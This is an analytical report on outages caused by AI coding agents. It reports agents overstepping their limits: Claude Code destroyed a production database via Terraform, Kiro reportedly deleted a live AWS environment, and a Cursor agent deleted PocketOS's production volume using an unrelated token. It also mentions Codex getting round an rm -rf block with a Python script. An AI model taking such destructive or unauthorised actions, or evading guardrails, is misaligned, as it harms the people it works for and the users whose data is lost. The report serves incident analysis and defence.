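| After Claude unpacked the archive | the course platform | the course platform |

Claude's reasoning was right for the state file it had just replaced. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", which explains the duplicates but only partly explains the loss. Terraform could delete the production database only after the correct state file was restored.

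The nightly backups had disappeared along with the database. Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to the AWS bill, and an engineer confirmed that AWS still had a snapshot that customers couldn't see. AWS restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion, and the table of students' answers came back with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had rebuilt much of the rest fairly quickly during the night with Terraform, because the configuration contained everything needed.

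### How a missing state differs from a truncated file

Let *C* be the set of resources in the configuration and *S* the set in the state. Leaving updates aside, `terraform apply` does this:

created = *C* − *S*, deleted = *S* − *C*

A truncated configuration makes *C* smaller, so Terraform deletes whatever the missing lines described, much as `iptables-restore` deleted the 600 firewall rules. When the state is missing instead, *S* is smaller and Terraform creates things that already exist. This is less destructive at first, but someone then has to clean up duplicates that presumably look almost the same as the originals, since both come from the same configuration.

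`terraform destroy` ignores this difference and deletes all of *S*. Its effect therefore depends entirely on the state file, which people seldom open.

The state file was empty at the start, so reading it in full wouldn't have helped then. But if Claude had run `terraform state list` just before `terraform destroy`, the output would have included the production database.

Unpacking the archive was also a destructive overwrite. It replaced Terraform's only record of the duplicates, so Terraform could no longer remove any that were left. A read-before-write rule in the harness's editing tools wouldn't have applied, because the agent unpacked the archive with a shell command. YoloFS could have restored the replaced file, but not the database.

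Terraform has a safeguard against mixing up state files. Each file has an identifier called a lineage, and if a team stores its state remotely, the upload command rejects a file with a different lineage unless the user forces it. Nothing checks the lineage when a program copies one local file over another. Grigorev has since moved the state to S3, which would have prevented the duplicates and probably the swap too.

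Without a usable state file, an agent has to work out what exists by querying the cloud, and agents haven't been very good at this. Yang and colleagues tested 372 cases in which someone had changed infrastructure outside Terraform and an agent had to update the configuration to match. A standard Claude agent got 49% right on the first attempt. Their system, NSync, got 80%, partly because it reads the cloud provider's log of every change. The same log would have helped in Grigorev's clean-up by showing which resources were created after 10 p.m.

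An agent may also read only part of a state file because the file is too large. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a small early trial in which a Terraform agent succeeded in only 33% of update tasks. The state didn't fit in the model's context window, so the agent worked with only part of it. Context windows are far larger now, but some companies also have much larger state files.

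### One missing block, seven deletions

Suppose a company describes two systems in a file called `main.tf`:

```
module "website" {
  source = "./website"
}

module "courses" {
  source = "./courses"
}
```

A module is a folder of configuration that another file can include. The `courses` folder describes seven resources:

| Resource | Needs | Contains data |
|---|---|---|
| network | – | no |
| subnet A | network | no |
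| subnet B | network | no |
| database subnet group | both subnets | no |
| database | subnet group | yes |
| application server | subnet A | no |
| load balancer | both subnets | no |

An agent changes a setting in the website module and writes `main.tf` back without the last block. The file is still valid. The `courses` folder is also untouched, so a reviewer who looks there finds the database described exactly as before. But nothing includes the folder any more, so all seven resources are in *S* and not in *C*. The plan ends like this:

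```
Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 7 to destroy.
```

When someone applies it, Terraform works backwards through the dependencies. It deletes the database, server and load balancer first, then the subnet group, then the subnets, and finally the network.

If the agent had deleted only the network's own block from the `courses` folder, the subnets would still have referred to it, and Terraform would have stopped with an error before planning any changes. This check doesn't protect against removing the whole system at once, because that leaves no references to missing blocks.

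### Estimating blast radius from a plan

In this example, removing three lines deletes a whole platform. The Terraform plan shows the deletion, and counting the resources the plan would create, update, replace and delete gives a first estimate of the blast radius.

Replacements are easy to overlook. Terraform can update some settings in place, but to change others it has to delete the resource and build a new one. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of switching a virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud from the standard type to "spot", a cheaper type that the provider can take back. The engineer edits one attribute, and Terraform replaces the machine. This is convenient for a server that stores nothing, but a replaced database usually comes back empty. Terraform's summary line counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion, so "1 to add, 1 to destroy" can mean harmlessly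 replacing one server with another or losing a customer database. Scalr, a company that sells Terraform management software, advises reviewers to read every deletion and replacement first, and to stop at any replacement that the author's description doesn't mention.

The counts also have to fit the request. Grigorev's first plan had about a hundred creations and presumably no deletions, so it would have passed a check for deletions alone. The problem was visible because the task needed only five or six creations. An agent could be required to predict the counts before it runs the plan, and to stop if the plan's counts are far from its prediction.

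The next step is to follow the dependencies to systems that the plan doesn't touch directly. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a formula for this, as part of a system that vets repairs to running services:

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

*a* is the action, and the sum runs over every service *s* within a set number of steps of the target. The weight *w*(*s*) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term is the probability that the action degrades the service. The system estimates this by simulating the action and measuring how much of the time the service is clearly slower or produces clearly more errors.

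The deletion of the course database can serve as an example, using invented numbers. The course application has a weight of 0.5 and fails completely. The website has a weight of 1, but it calls the course application for only one page and is degraded 10% of the time. A program that prints certificates has a weight of 0.02 and fails completely.

*B* = 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.62

Deleting the storage that contains the only backup gives a *B* of 0, because no service calls that storage in normal operation. The formula suits its original purpose of avoiding outages during repairs, but it measures interruption, not permanent loss. Grigorev's recovery shows why the two need separate treatment. The network and servers were quick to rebuild from text, but recovering the students' work depended on a copy that Grigorev didn't know existed.

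For a Terraform plan, I expect a simple rule to work better than a single score: any deletion or replacement of a resource that contains data counts as high risk, regardless of traffic or how short the plan is. In the seven-resource example, only the database deletion would count as high risk. The other six deletions would still cause an outage, but for hours at most.

### How well models and automated checks judge infrastructure changes

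Research so far gives only indirect evidence on whether a model can make this assessment, and much of that evidence is discouraging. The appeal of using a model is that it can read a plan in seconds.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents become more careful when more is at stake. They gave five combinations of model and harness 69 operational tasks, each in 32 wordings. Half of the wordings placed the task in a contained setting (low impact) and half on a shared or production system (high impact). The agents acted almost as often in the high-impact cases (64.0%) as in the low-impact ones (65.5%).

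How clearly the instruction named its target mattered far more. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe when the instruction named one exact object, compared with 8.6% when the wording was vaguest. "Only the new resources" is vague in this sense when each new resource closely resembles one in production. The study used small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and no person could intervene, so today's best agents may well do better.

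Agents also seem to be weak at clean-up, which is what Claude was doing when it ran `terraform destroy`. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 agent configurations repair broken infrastructure. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked but only 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. Only two of the 12 tasks included clean-up checks, so the second figure is shaky. Destructive shortcuts were rare, but a single one can cause serious damage. A review of 16,511 recorded commands flagged three destructive file operations, including deleting live database files and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its group.

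Automated checks have a different weakness, which is that they test something narrower than safety. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, asked three older models to fix security flaws in Terraform files, then put each fix through five increasingly strict checks. For the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, these were some of the results on 96 fixes:

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| The scanner no longer reports the flaw | 83.3% |
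| Terraform can produce a plan | 39.6% |
| The scanner reports no flaws at all | 10.4% |

More worryingly, when people examined the 14 fixes whose plans could be compared before and after, they found that 10 had left the flaw in place. The other 54 fixes to real-world files didn't get that far, often because the test environment couldn't load what Terraform needed. In one recurring pattern, the model rearranged an access policy so that it no longer matched the scanner's rule. The plan was valid, but the policy still granted access to everything. The share of failed fixes was between 57.1% and 71.4% for the other two models, so the problem wasn't limited to one product, though the numbers are small.

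A failed check is also weak evidence of danger. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote the most files that passed Terraform's validation command, but only 73.1% of those files produced a plan, the lowest rate among the seven models. Most failures across all the models occurred simply because the file needed a value, such as a region, that nobody had supplied.

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 proposed infrastructure changes from GitHub for *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* In 2,645 matched pairs, agents introduced wasteful or fragile design choices in 10.4% of changes and people in 10.3%. The most common were keeping no remote state, which was also true of Grigorev's project, and putting too much into one configuration, which his project came close to doing. The study also used a model to label changes that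 would destroy or replace a resource containing data. Only three of the 240 changes checked by hand were of that type, too few to tell whether the labels could be trusted.

Human review is a weak baseline for catching risky changes. *SENTRY* (2026), which describes a risk-scoring system for financial institutions, reports that many major incidents at such institutions began with changes that people had rated low risk after reviews averaging 10 minutes.

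None of these studies gave a model a finished Terraform plan and asked whether it was safe to apply. A current model would probably notice that a plan deletes a database if the plan covered seven resources. I'd be less confident with hundreds, partly because the harness may shorten the plan. Claude Code, for instance, previews only the beginning of long output, and Terraform prints its totals at the end. Ordinary code can read the whole plan, so it should count the deletions, and a model can help explain the result.

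### Deletion protection, `prevent_destroy` and policy checks

Grigorev has since turned on two settings that protect the database from deletion. One is Terraform's `prevent_destroy`, which is set in the resource's configuration block. If a plan would delete that resource, Terraform stops with an error and carries out none of the plan. With this line, `terraform destroy` would have failed that evening and the whole platform would have stayed up.

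The `prevent_destroy` setting works only while it remains in the configuration. In the seven-resource example, the agent's rewrite dropped the entire `courses` module, so it would also have dropped a `prevent_destroy` line inside that module, and Terraform would have deleted the database. The setting therefore guards against a bad command but not against a rewrite based on a partial read. It also has no effect on deletions made with AWS's own tools, which Claude was using earlier that evening.

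The other setting is AWS's deletion protection, which AWS stores with the database. When it is on, AWS refuses any request to delete the database, whichever program sends it and whatever the configuration contains. If it had been on that evening, `terraform destroy` would still have removed the servers and load balancers and taken the platform down, but the students' work would have survived. Grigorev acknowledges that an agent with enough access can switch the protection off first, but he values the extra step.

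A policy check is a program that reads a plan and rejects it if it breaks a rule. *ARPaCCino* (2025), a system in which a model writes such rules, gives an example that denies any virtual machine without exactly four processor cores. That rule reads the part of the plan that describes the infrastructure after the change. A rule against deletions can't work that way, because a deleted database simply isn't there. It has to read the list of changes instead:

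```
deny contains msg if {
  r := input.resource_changes[_]
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  r.change.actions[_] == "delete"
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

Terraform records a replacement as a deletion plus a creation, so the rule also catches replacements. It would have rejected the plan with seven deletions.

| Safeguard | `terraform destroy`, as Claude ran it | Deletion with AWS's own tools | Block missing from the configuration |
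|---|---|---|---|
| `prevent_destroy` | stops everything | no effect | no effect |
| AWS deletion protection | saves the database only | saves the database | saves the database only |
| Policy check in a deployment service | no effect | no effect | stops everything |

The policy check has no effect in the first column because Claude ran Terraform directly on a laptop. A check works only if every plan has to pass through it, so the agent can't hold credentials that let it apply changes itself. Grigorev mentions Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform from a shared service after someone approves, but considers it overkill for one person who would be approving their own requests.

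A solo developer can get part of the benefit for free by saving the plan to a file, reading it, and then applying that file. Terraform makes only the changes in the file, and refuses to apply it if the state has changed since the plan was saved. If Claude had saved a plan to delete the duplicates before it unpacked the archive, Terraform would have rejected that plan afterwards. If it had made the plan after unpacking, the plan would have listed the production database for deletion, where Grigorev could have seen it. OpenClaw's hash check works similarly, but in this case such a check would have caught the actual mistake.

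AWS's deletion protection seems the most worthwhile of these, since it takes one setting and covers all three columns for the most important resource. `prevent_destroy` is worth adding because it can also avert the outage.

### What a plan cannot reveal

A Terraform plan covers only what is in the configuration or the state. It would have listed the deletion of Grigorev's database but not of the nightly backups, because AWS made those and Terraform didn't manage them. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, didn't know that deleting the database would also delete its backups.

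Grigorev's new backups are therefore independent of both. Each night a program exports the data to S3 as ordinary files, and AWS keeps earlier versions in case something deletes them. The alexeyondata post also describes a daily test that builds a database from the latest automatic backup and runs a query on it. The test may be the most valuable change, because it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted what would go wrong.

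Plans also leave out effects that pass through connections Terraform has no record of, such as a hard-coded address that the website might use to call the course application. Scalr points out that Terraform can also trigger actions in outside systems without changing any resource, so a count of resource changes misses them. Changes to the values that one project passes to another can also break something that isn't in the plan.

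A plan can also show a change without showing why it is dangerous. Yang and colleagues warn that Terraform, like `iptables-restore`, undoes emergency fixes that nobody has added to the configuration. The plan might list a small update, such as going from four servers to two, without showing that someone doubled the number the night before to keep the site running.

A Terraform plan can't show that the state file is the wrong one. Grigorev's first plan accurately compared the configuration with an empty record.

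### Grigorev's view of the fault

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote, citing over-reliance on the agent to run Terraform, a failure to fully test restoring from backups, and a database that was too easy to delete. Grigorev told Rootly that Claude wasn't to blame, because Grigorev had seen the command and let it run. But Grigorev also said they would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `terraform destroy` if they had been working by hand.

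I think this understates the agent's responsibility. Claude had given good advice at the start about separate projects. But it had instructions to delete only the new resources, and it replaced the state file itself. It then skipped the check a careful engineer would have made of what the state contained, and ran a command that deletes all of it. Grigorev is more convincing when he says that the setup shouldn't have let one mistake reach production.

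After the deletion, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and now reads each plan and runs it by hand. Grigorev doubts that blocking particular commands would be enough, citing a post about Codex writing a Python script to delete files after a guardrail blocked `rm -rf`. Grigorev thinks an agent working on anything serious should have no access to production, but hasn't fully done this. The new project has its own Terraform configuration but shares an AWS account with the course platform, because a second account seemed like too much overhead for one person.

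## Amazon: outages in which the role of AI is disputed

Grigorev's published account of how Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club database is detailed enough for outsiders to judge how far the agent was to blame. Amazon has disclosed much less about two sets of outages that the Financial Times linked to AI tools in early 2026. The public evidence is mostly anonymous sources, leaked documents and two short rebuttals from Amazon. It shows that engineers were using AI tools in some of these outages, but not whether the tools made the outages more likely.

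### Cost Explorer in China, December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in mainland China in mid-December 2025, reportedly for 13 hours. The Financial Times described the failure in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes, and Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

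An environment usually means the machines, programs and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch is a common way to fix a fault on a test copy, but on a live service customers have to wait until the new environment works.

In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a consultant's commentary on the affair, Quinn (2026) adds that Kiro replaced the environment through CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, but doesn't give a source. If this is right, the agent may have needed only one command to delete the environment. CloudFormation groups resources into stacks, and deleting a stack removes nearly everything in it by default, much as `terraform destroy` does.

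Amazon replied on 20 February in a post on its corporate site. It confirmed an interruption but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, with no effect on storage, databases or computing. According to the post, no customers had asked about it. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

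The post doesn't mention the 13 hours. The extent of the outage is also slightly unclear. AWS told Techzine that it affected one of two regions in mainland China (*AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*), while Quinn writes that Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's mainland China operation. Both could be true if one region ran the service for both.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, which The Decoder describes as involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon. The newspaper had already reported Amazon's statement that no customer-facing AWS service was affected.

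### What a misconfigured role explains

In its post, Amazon blames the Cost Explorer outage on a "misconfigured role". An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as staff and didn't need the usual approval. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon says that the permissions were broader than expected and that the involvement of AI was a coincidence.

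Suppose an engineer has to find out why a cost report shows the wrong total. The job only requires permission to read logs and restart one program, but the engineer's role also permits deleting the whole environment. An agent that works under the same role can use every permission in it, including those the engineer may have forgotten or never noticed.

If the role hadn't permitted deletion, AWS would have refused the command whether it came from Kiro, a script or the engineer. Amazon is therefore right that better access controls would have prevented the outage. They are also the more dependable remedy, because they work even when the agent makes a bad decision.

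But the Cost Explorer outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and a decision to delete. Amazon's explanation covers only the permission, not why a person or an AI agent chose to rebuild a live service. The Financial Times's sources attributed that decision to the agent.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several failures in early March. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider, which NDTV summarises, give figures for two of them:

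| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers saw | wrong delivery times at checkout | no checkout, prices or account details |
| Lost orders | 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Reported cause | Amazon Q was one of the triggers | a change made without the formal approval process |

The second outage lasted about six hours and accounts for 98% of the lost orders in the table. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment". Its reported cause is a missing approval. The outage with a reported link to an AI tool was by far the smaller of the two, although much of the coverage treated the whole week as a story about AI.

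On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology staff discussed the failures at a meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the online store's infrastructure, had written to them that the site's availability "has not been good recently". A document for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed that reference before the meeting. Roytburg credits this detail to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits it to CNBC.

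The removal is weak evidence for either side. Amazon may have removed the statement because it was embarrassing or because the incidents didn't support it.

Amazon published its second rebuttal on 11 March. It answers most of the reported claims directly:

| Reported from internal documents and emails | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes were a factor in a trend of incidents | One recent incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
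| Senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff | False |
| Staff had to attend a special meeting about the outages | It was a regular weekly operations meeting |

Amazon also denied that AWS was involved, which some outlets had reported.

The 90-day "code safety reset" is compatible with these denials because, by NDTV's account, it applies whether or not an AI tool helped write the code. Engineers changing any of about 335 critical systems would need two reviewers and would have to document the change. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". It fits the 5 March outage particularly well, since the change involved had reportedly skipped the approval process.

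Amazon's post says the Financial Times corrected some of its first assertions, but doesn't say which. Amazon may also have changed its own wording. On 12 March, Roytburg quoted the post as blaming advice that "an agent" had inferred from an old wiki, while the published version says "an AI tool". The difference matters a little because an agent can act on a system, whereas this tool apparently only advised an engineer, who then acted.

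### Advice from an outdated wiki

In the one incident that involved AI, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't give the date, but this seems likely to be the 2 March outage because that outage was reportedly linked to Amazon Q.

The tool may well have read the whole wiki page. If so, its mistake would resemble an agent's use of an old copy of a file, but the usual checks wouldn't catch it. OpenClaw's hash and Claude Code's exact match both detect whether a text has changed since the agent read it. This page hadn't changed, but it no longer matched the system it described. To catch the mistake, the tool or the engineer would have had to compare the page's advice with the live system before acting on it.

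In the same post, Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting one user error spread too far. This is hard to accept as written, since the inaccurate advice came from an AI tool. Presumably Amazon means that an engineer could have read the same page and made the same mistake. That's possible. But an engineer who opens a wiki page can often see that nobody has edited it for years, and may remember that the system has since changed, whereas advice in a chat window may come without either clue.

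### Would a person have done the same?

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role can cause trouble with any tool, or without one. This argument has plenty of support. Astronomer's web interface wiped customers' secrets with no AI involved, and according to Engadget, Amazon attributed an earlier AWS outage to a bug in its automation software. An engineer with permission to delete an environment could also choose to rebuild it at the wrong moment.

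Amazon's critics reply that agents do such things more readily than people. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve problems without intervening. An engineer who wanted to delete a live environment would probably hesitate, ask a colleague or wait for a quiet hour. An agent can decide and act within minutes, using only the information in its context window. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted about as often on production systems as in contained settings, which is consistent with the critics' argument.

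Research published in June 2026 by two AWS scientists, Gaurav Gupta and Vatshank Chaturvedi, provides some of the best support for the critics. As Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in *‘We may be flying blind’*, agents that reason for a long time without checking their surroundings form assumptions about the state of a system, and then issue commands based on them. The longer the agents reason, the further these assumptions drift from reality. The research concerns agents in general and doesn't address the Cost Explorer outage, but it weakens the idea that an agent is just another developer tool. A script may contain its author's mistakes, but it doesn't form a mistaken theory of its own about what is wrong and then invent a repair.

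Quinn objects that Amazon credits AI for its productivity and blames people for its errors. This is a fair complaint about public relations, but it doesn't show what caused the outages. Quinn also doesn't think that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages are unusual.

Amazon and its critics are partly arguing about different things. Amazon claims that a person could have caused the same outage, which is almost certainly true. The critics claim that an agent is more likely to cause such an outage, and one example of a person doing so wouldn't refute that.

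### What the logs could settle

Amazon probably has records that could resolve much of the Cost Explorer dispute. The Decoder mentions an internal review of the outage, which Amazon hasn't published.

The engineer's request is the first thing to check. "User error" is a good description if the engineer told Kiro to delete and rebuild the environment, because the agent then carried out a bad instruction. It is misleading if the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro chose the deletion, regardless of what the role permitted. The log of tool calls would also show whether Kiro asked for approval and whether anyone had time to read the approval request.

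The text in the agent's context matters just as much. Kiro may have deleted the environment despite a label in its context marking it as live, which would be poor judgement. Or the context may have contained nothing to distinguish the environment from a test copy, in which case a new employee might have done no better. The harness may also have truncated a list of the environment's contents, which would make the outage a case of partial reading. However, neither Amazon's posts nor the press accounts of these outages mention a truncated read or a whole-file rewrite.

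Even complete logs would show only what happened once. Amazon could test whether the agent made the deletion more likely by rebuilding the fault in an isolated copy of the environment, then giving the same request and the same role to the agent 100 times and to a few dozen engineers. If Kiro deleted the environment in 30 runs and none of the engineers did, it would be hard to defend calling the agent's involvement a "coincidence". Anoop Deoras, AWS's director of applied science for agents, told Lichtenberg that agents need a sandbox to test ideas and fail safely in, so the company has other reasons to build such copies.

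### Failure rates with and without AI

To judge whether AI makes outages more likely in general, one must compare the failure rate of changes made with AI to that of changes made without it. Counting the outages that involve AI isn't enough. Techzine reports that Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and at that level of use, many outages will involve an AI tool by chance.

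Let *a* be the share of all changes that engineers make with AI, and *o* the share of outages that follow such changes. The failure rate with AI, divided by the rate without it, is

*o* / (1 − *o*) ÷ *a* / (1 − *a*)

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 600 of them with AI, and has 20 outages, 15 of them after AI-assisted changes. AI-assisted changes then fail twice as often as the others, at 2.5% (15/600) compared with 1.25% (5/400). If engineers had used AI for 750 of the changes instead, both rates would be 2%, and the same 15 outages would not be evidence that AI-assisted changes are riskier.

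There are too few retail outages to determine whether AI-assisted changes are riskier than others. If one of four incidents involved AI and engineers used AI for half their changes, the outage rate for AI-assisted changes would be a third of the rate for other changes, but a comparison based on four outages is unreliable. Serious outages are rare, so a reliable comparison needs many changes. At one outage per 1,000 changes, 10,000 AI-assisted changes and 10,000 others would produce about ten outages each, and a result of 15 against 10 could easily be chance.

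The changes also have to be comparable. Engineers may give agents easy work, which would make AI look safe, or urgent repairs to live systems, which would make it look dangerous. The engineers' experience matters too. Nolan cites a July 2025 Fastly survey in which senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones.

Published figures on code defects give some indirect evidence. CodeRabbit, a code review firm, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code, according to Nolan. The security firm Apiiro found that developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those who didn't. Because Apiiro compared developers, part of the gap may reflect how much more code those using AI produced.

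These figures are a poor guide to outages. Review and testing remove many defects before a change reaches customers, and an untidy function may never cause a failure. CodeRabbit's report, from December 2025, predates several generations of better models. Barrak and colleagues, who looked specifically at infrastructure files, found bad design choices in almost the same share of changes by agents and by people. The studies give some reason to expect more defects in AI-written code from 2025, but they don't provide a failure rate that applies to Amazon.

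AI could have contributed to a rise in outages even if Amazon is right that no AI-written code was at fault in March. If AI lets engineers make twice as many changes and each is as safe as before, outages will still double. NDTV reports that the larger amount of code has strained Amazon's review process, and one Amazon engineer told Nolan that people come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop reviewing code altogether.

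### How databases record a disputed cause

Incident databases can leave out the fact that an outage's cause is disputed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically summarises AI incidents from news reports. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the retail outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and includes AWS among the services affected. Amazon denies both claims. The monitor's entry on Kiro, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), mentions Amazon's explanation of user error but describes the tool's actions as central.

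AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the Cost Explorer outage more carefully, using "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout and including Amazon's denial. But its machine-generated labels give "AI" as the main cause, and the entry even lists Cost Explorer, the service that went down, among the AI systems allegedly implicated.

A researcher who counts entries by their labels would add this outage to the total caused by AI without seeing the denial. A separate label for disputed causes would fix this, and so would recording the agent's action and the faulty permission as two contributing factors. The YoloFS paper similarly allows one report to be attributed to the harness, the model and the user at once.

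### Letting an agent investigate but not change

Amazon has since reduced the pressure to use AI for its own sake. Lichtenberg reports that on 29 May it shut down KiroRank, an internal leaderboard that some employees had reportedly tried to climb by giving agents pointless tasks. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use.

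Amazon still uses agents on live systems, in at least one case with a narrower role. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's own servers. When an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent posted a diagnosis, the evidence for it and a recommended next step in less than 14 minutes. The engineer on call then decided what to do.

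Of this agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information, and Somarouthu points out that the rest can be restricted. If a person had to approve the rest, they would get about 31 requests per 1,000 calls, probably few enough to read each one properly. Under the same arrangement, Kiro could still have proposed deleting the Cost Explorer environment, but an engineer would have had to approve it. The engineer could still approve a bad proposal, just as an engineer accepted the advice from the outdated wiki.

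## Cloudflare and PocketOS: limiting what one command can delete

An engineer who approves a deletion can still be wrong about how much it will delete. In early 2026, deletions at two companies removed far more than anyone had intended. At Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, an ordinary clean-up program took about 1,100 customer address ranges off the internet. At PocketOS, a small software company, a Cursor agent deleted the live database with one request. AI's role is clearer in these cases than in Amazon's outages because the companies involved published their own accounts.

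### An empty value that selected every address range

Cloudflare's Bring Your Own IP (BYOIP) service handles traffic to blocks of internet addresses that its customers own. Cloudflare announces each block, or prefix, to other networks through the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to advertise the addresses they can reach. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement and nobody else makes one, traffic to those addresses has no route.

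Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes from the service, and engineers did this by hand. As Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, the company wrote a clean-up task to replace this manual work, which it considered risky. The task asked an internal server for the prefixes awaiting deletion:

```
/v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

If `pending_delete` had a value, the server returned only the prefixes awaiting deletion. The request included the parameter without a value, so the server got an empty string, skipped the filter and returned every BYOIP prefix. The task then began to delete them all.

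The programmers had included a filter in the request, but in a form the server ignored. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, thinks the server expected something like `?pending_delete=true`. A reviewer could easily miss this mistake, because the request contains the right word. Hochstein at first took it for a missing filter, like a database command that deletes rows without specifying which ones.

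The server could have rejected the empty value, and Cloudflare plans stricter rules for such requests. The server also kept prefixes awaiting deletion in a separate table, so the task could have looked up each prefix there before removing it.

The faulty code had been in Cloudflare's code base since 5 February. Engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow, but not the task running on its own, and the sample data in their test environment was inadequate. The report does not attribute the outage to AI.

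The task ran from 17:56 to 18:46 UTC, when an engineer identified it and shut it down. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 BYOIP prefixes, or roughly 22 a minute. At that pace, withdrawing the rest would have taken another two and a half hours.

### Why recovery took hours

Websites and applications on the withdrawn prefixes became unreachable, and visitors' connections timed out without finding a route. The outage affected several products, including Magic Transit, which protects customers' own networks. The website for 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public service for looking up internet addresses, returned errors, but the lookups still worked.

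Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline ends at 23:03, which is 5 hours and 7 minutes after the task began. In either case, most of the time went on repairs. The task had also deleted some of the prefixes' service bindings, the settings that assign a prefix to a Cloudflare product, so customers needed different repairs:

| What the task had removed | How service returned |
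|---|---|
| The announcement | The customer switched it back on in the dashboard |
| The announcement and some bindings | The customer could restore some prefixes but not others |
| The announcement and all bindings | Cloudflare sent the settings to every machine on its network again |

About 800 prefixes were back by around 20:20. The other 300 or so had lost their bindings, and Cloudflare finished restoring them at 23:03. Cloudflare kept customers' settings in the same database that its operational programs changed, so it had no quick way to return to an earlier version, and engineers had to recover data from snapshots.

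### A token for domain names that could delete a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder describes the deletion of 24 April 2026 in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage where a database on Railway keeps its data.

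The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume contained the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domain names. According to Railway's reply (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), it was an account token, which has the broadest access Railway offers.

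Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the token creation page didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* partly supports both. A workspace token is limited to one workspace, and a project token to one environment, such as production. But the documentation describes no limit on what these tokens can do within that scope, such as allowing them to manage domains but not delete volumes.

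When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the test and live environments shared the volume's ID. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than a confession because a model can write a plausible explanation of a past action whether or not that explanation describes what led to the action. The agent's explanation is consistent with the deletion request, which contains an ID and nothing about the environment.

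### What happened to the backups

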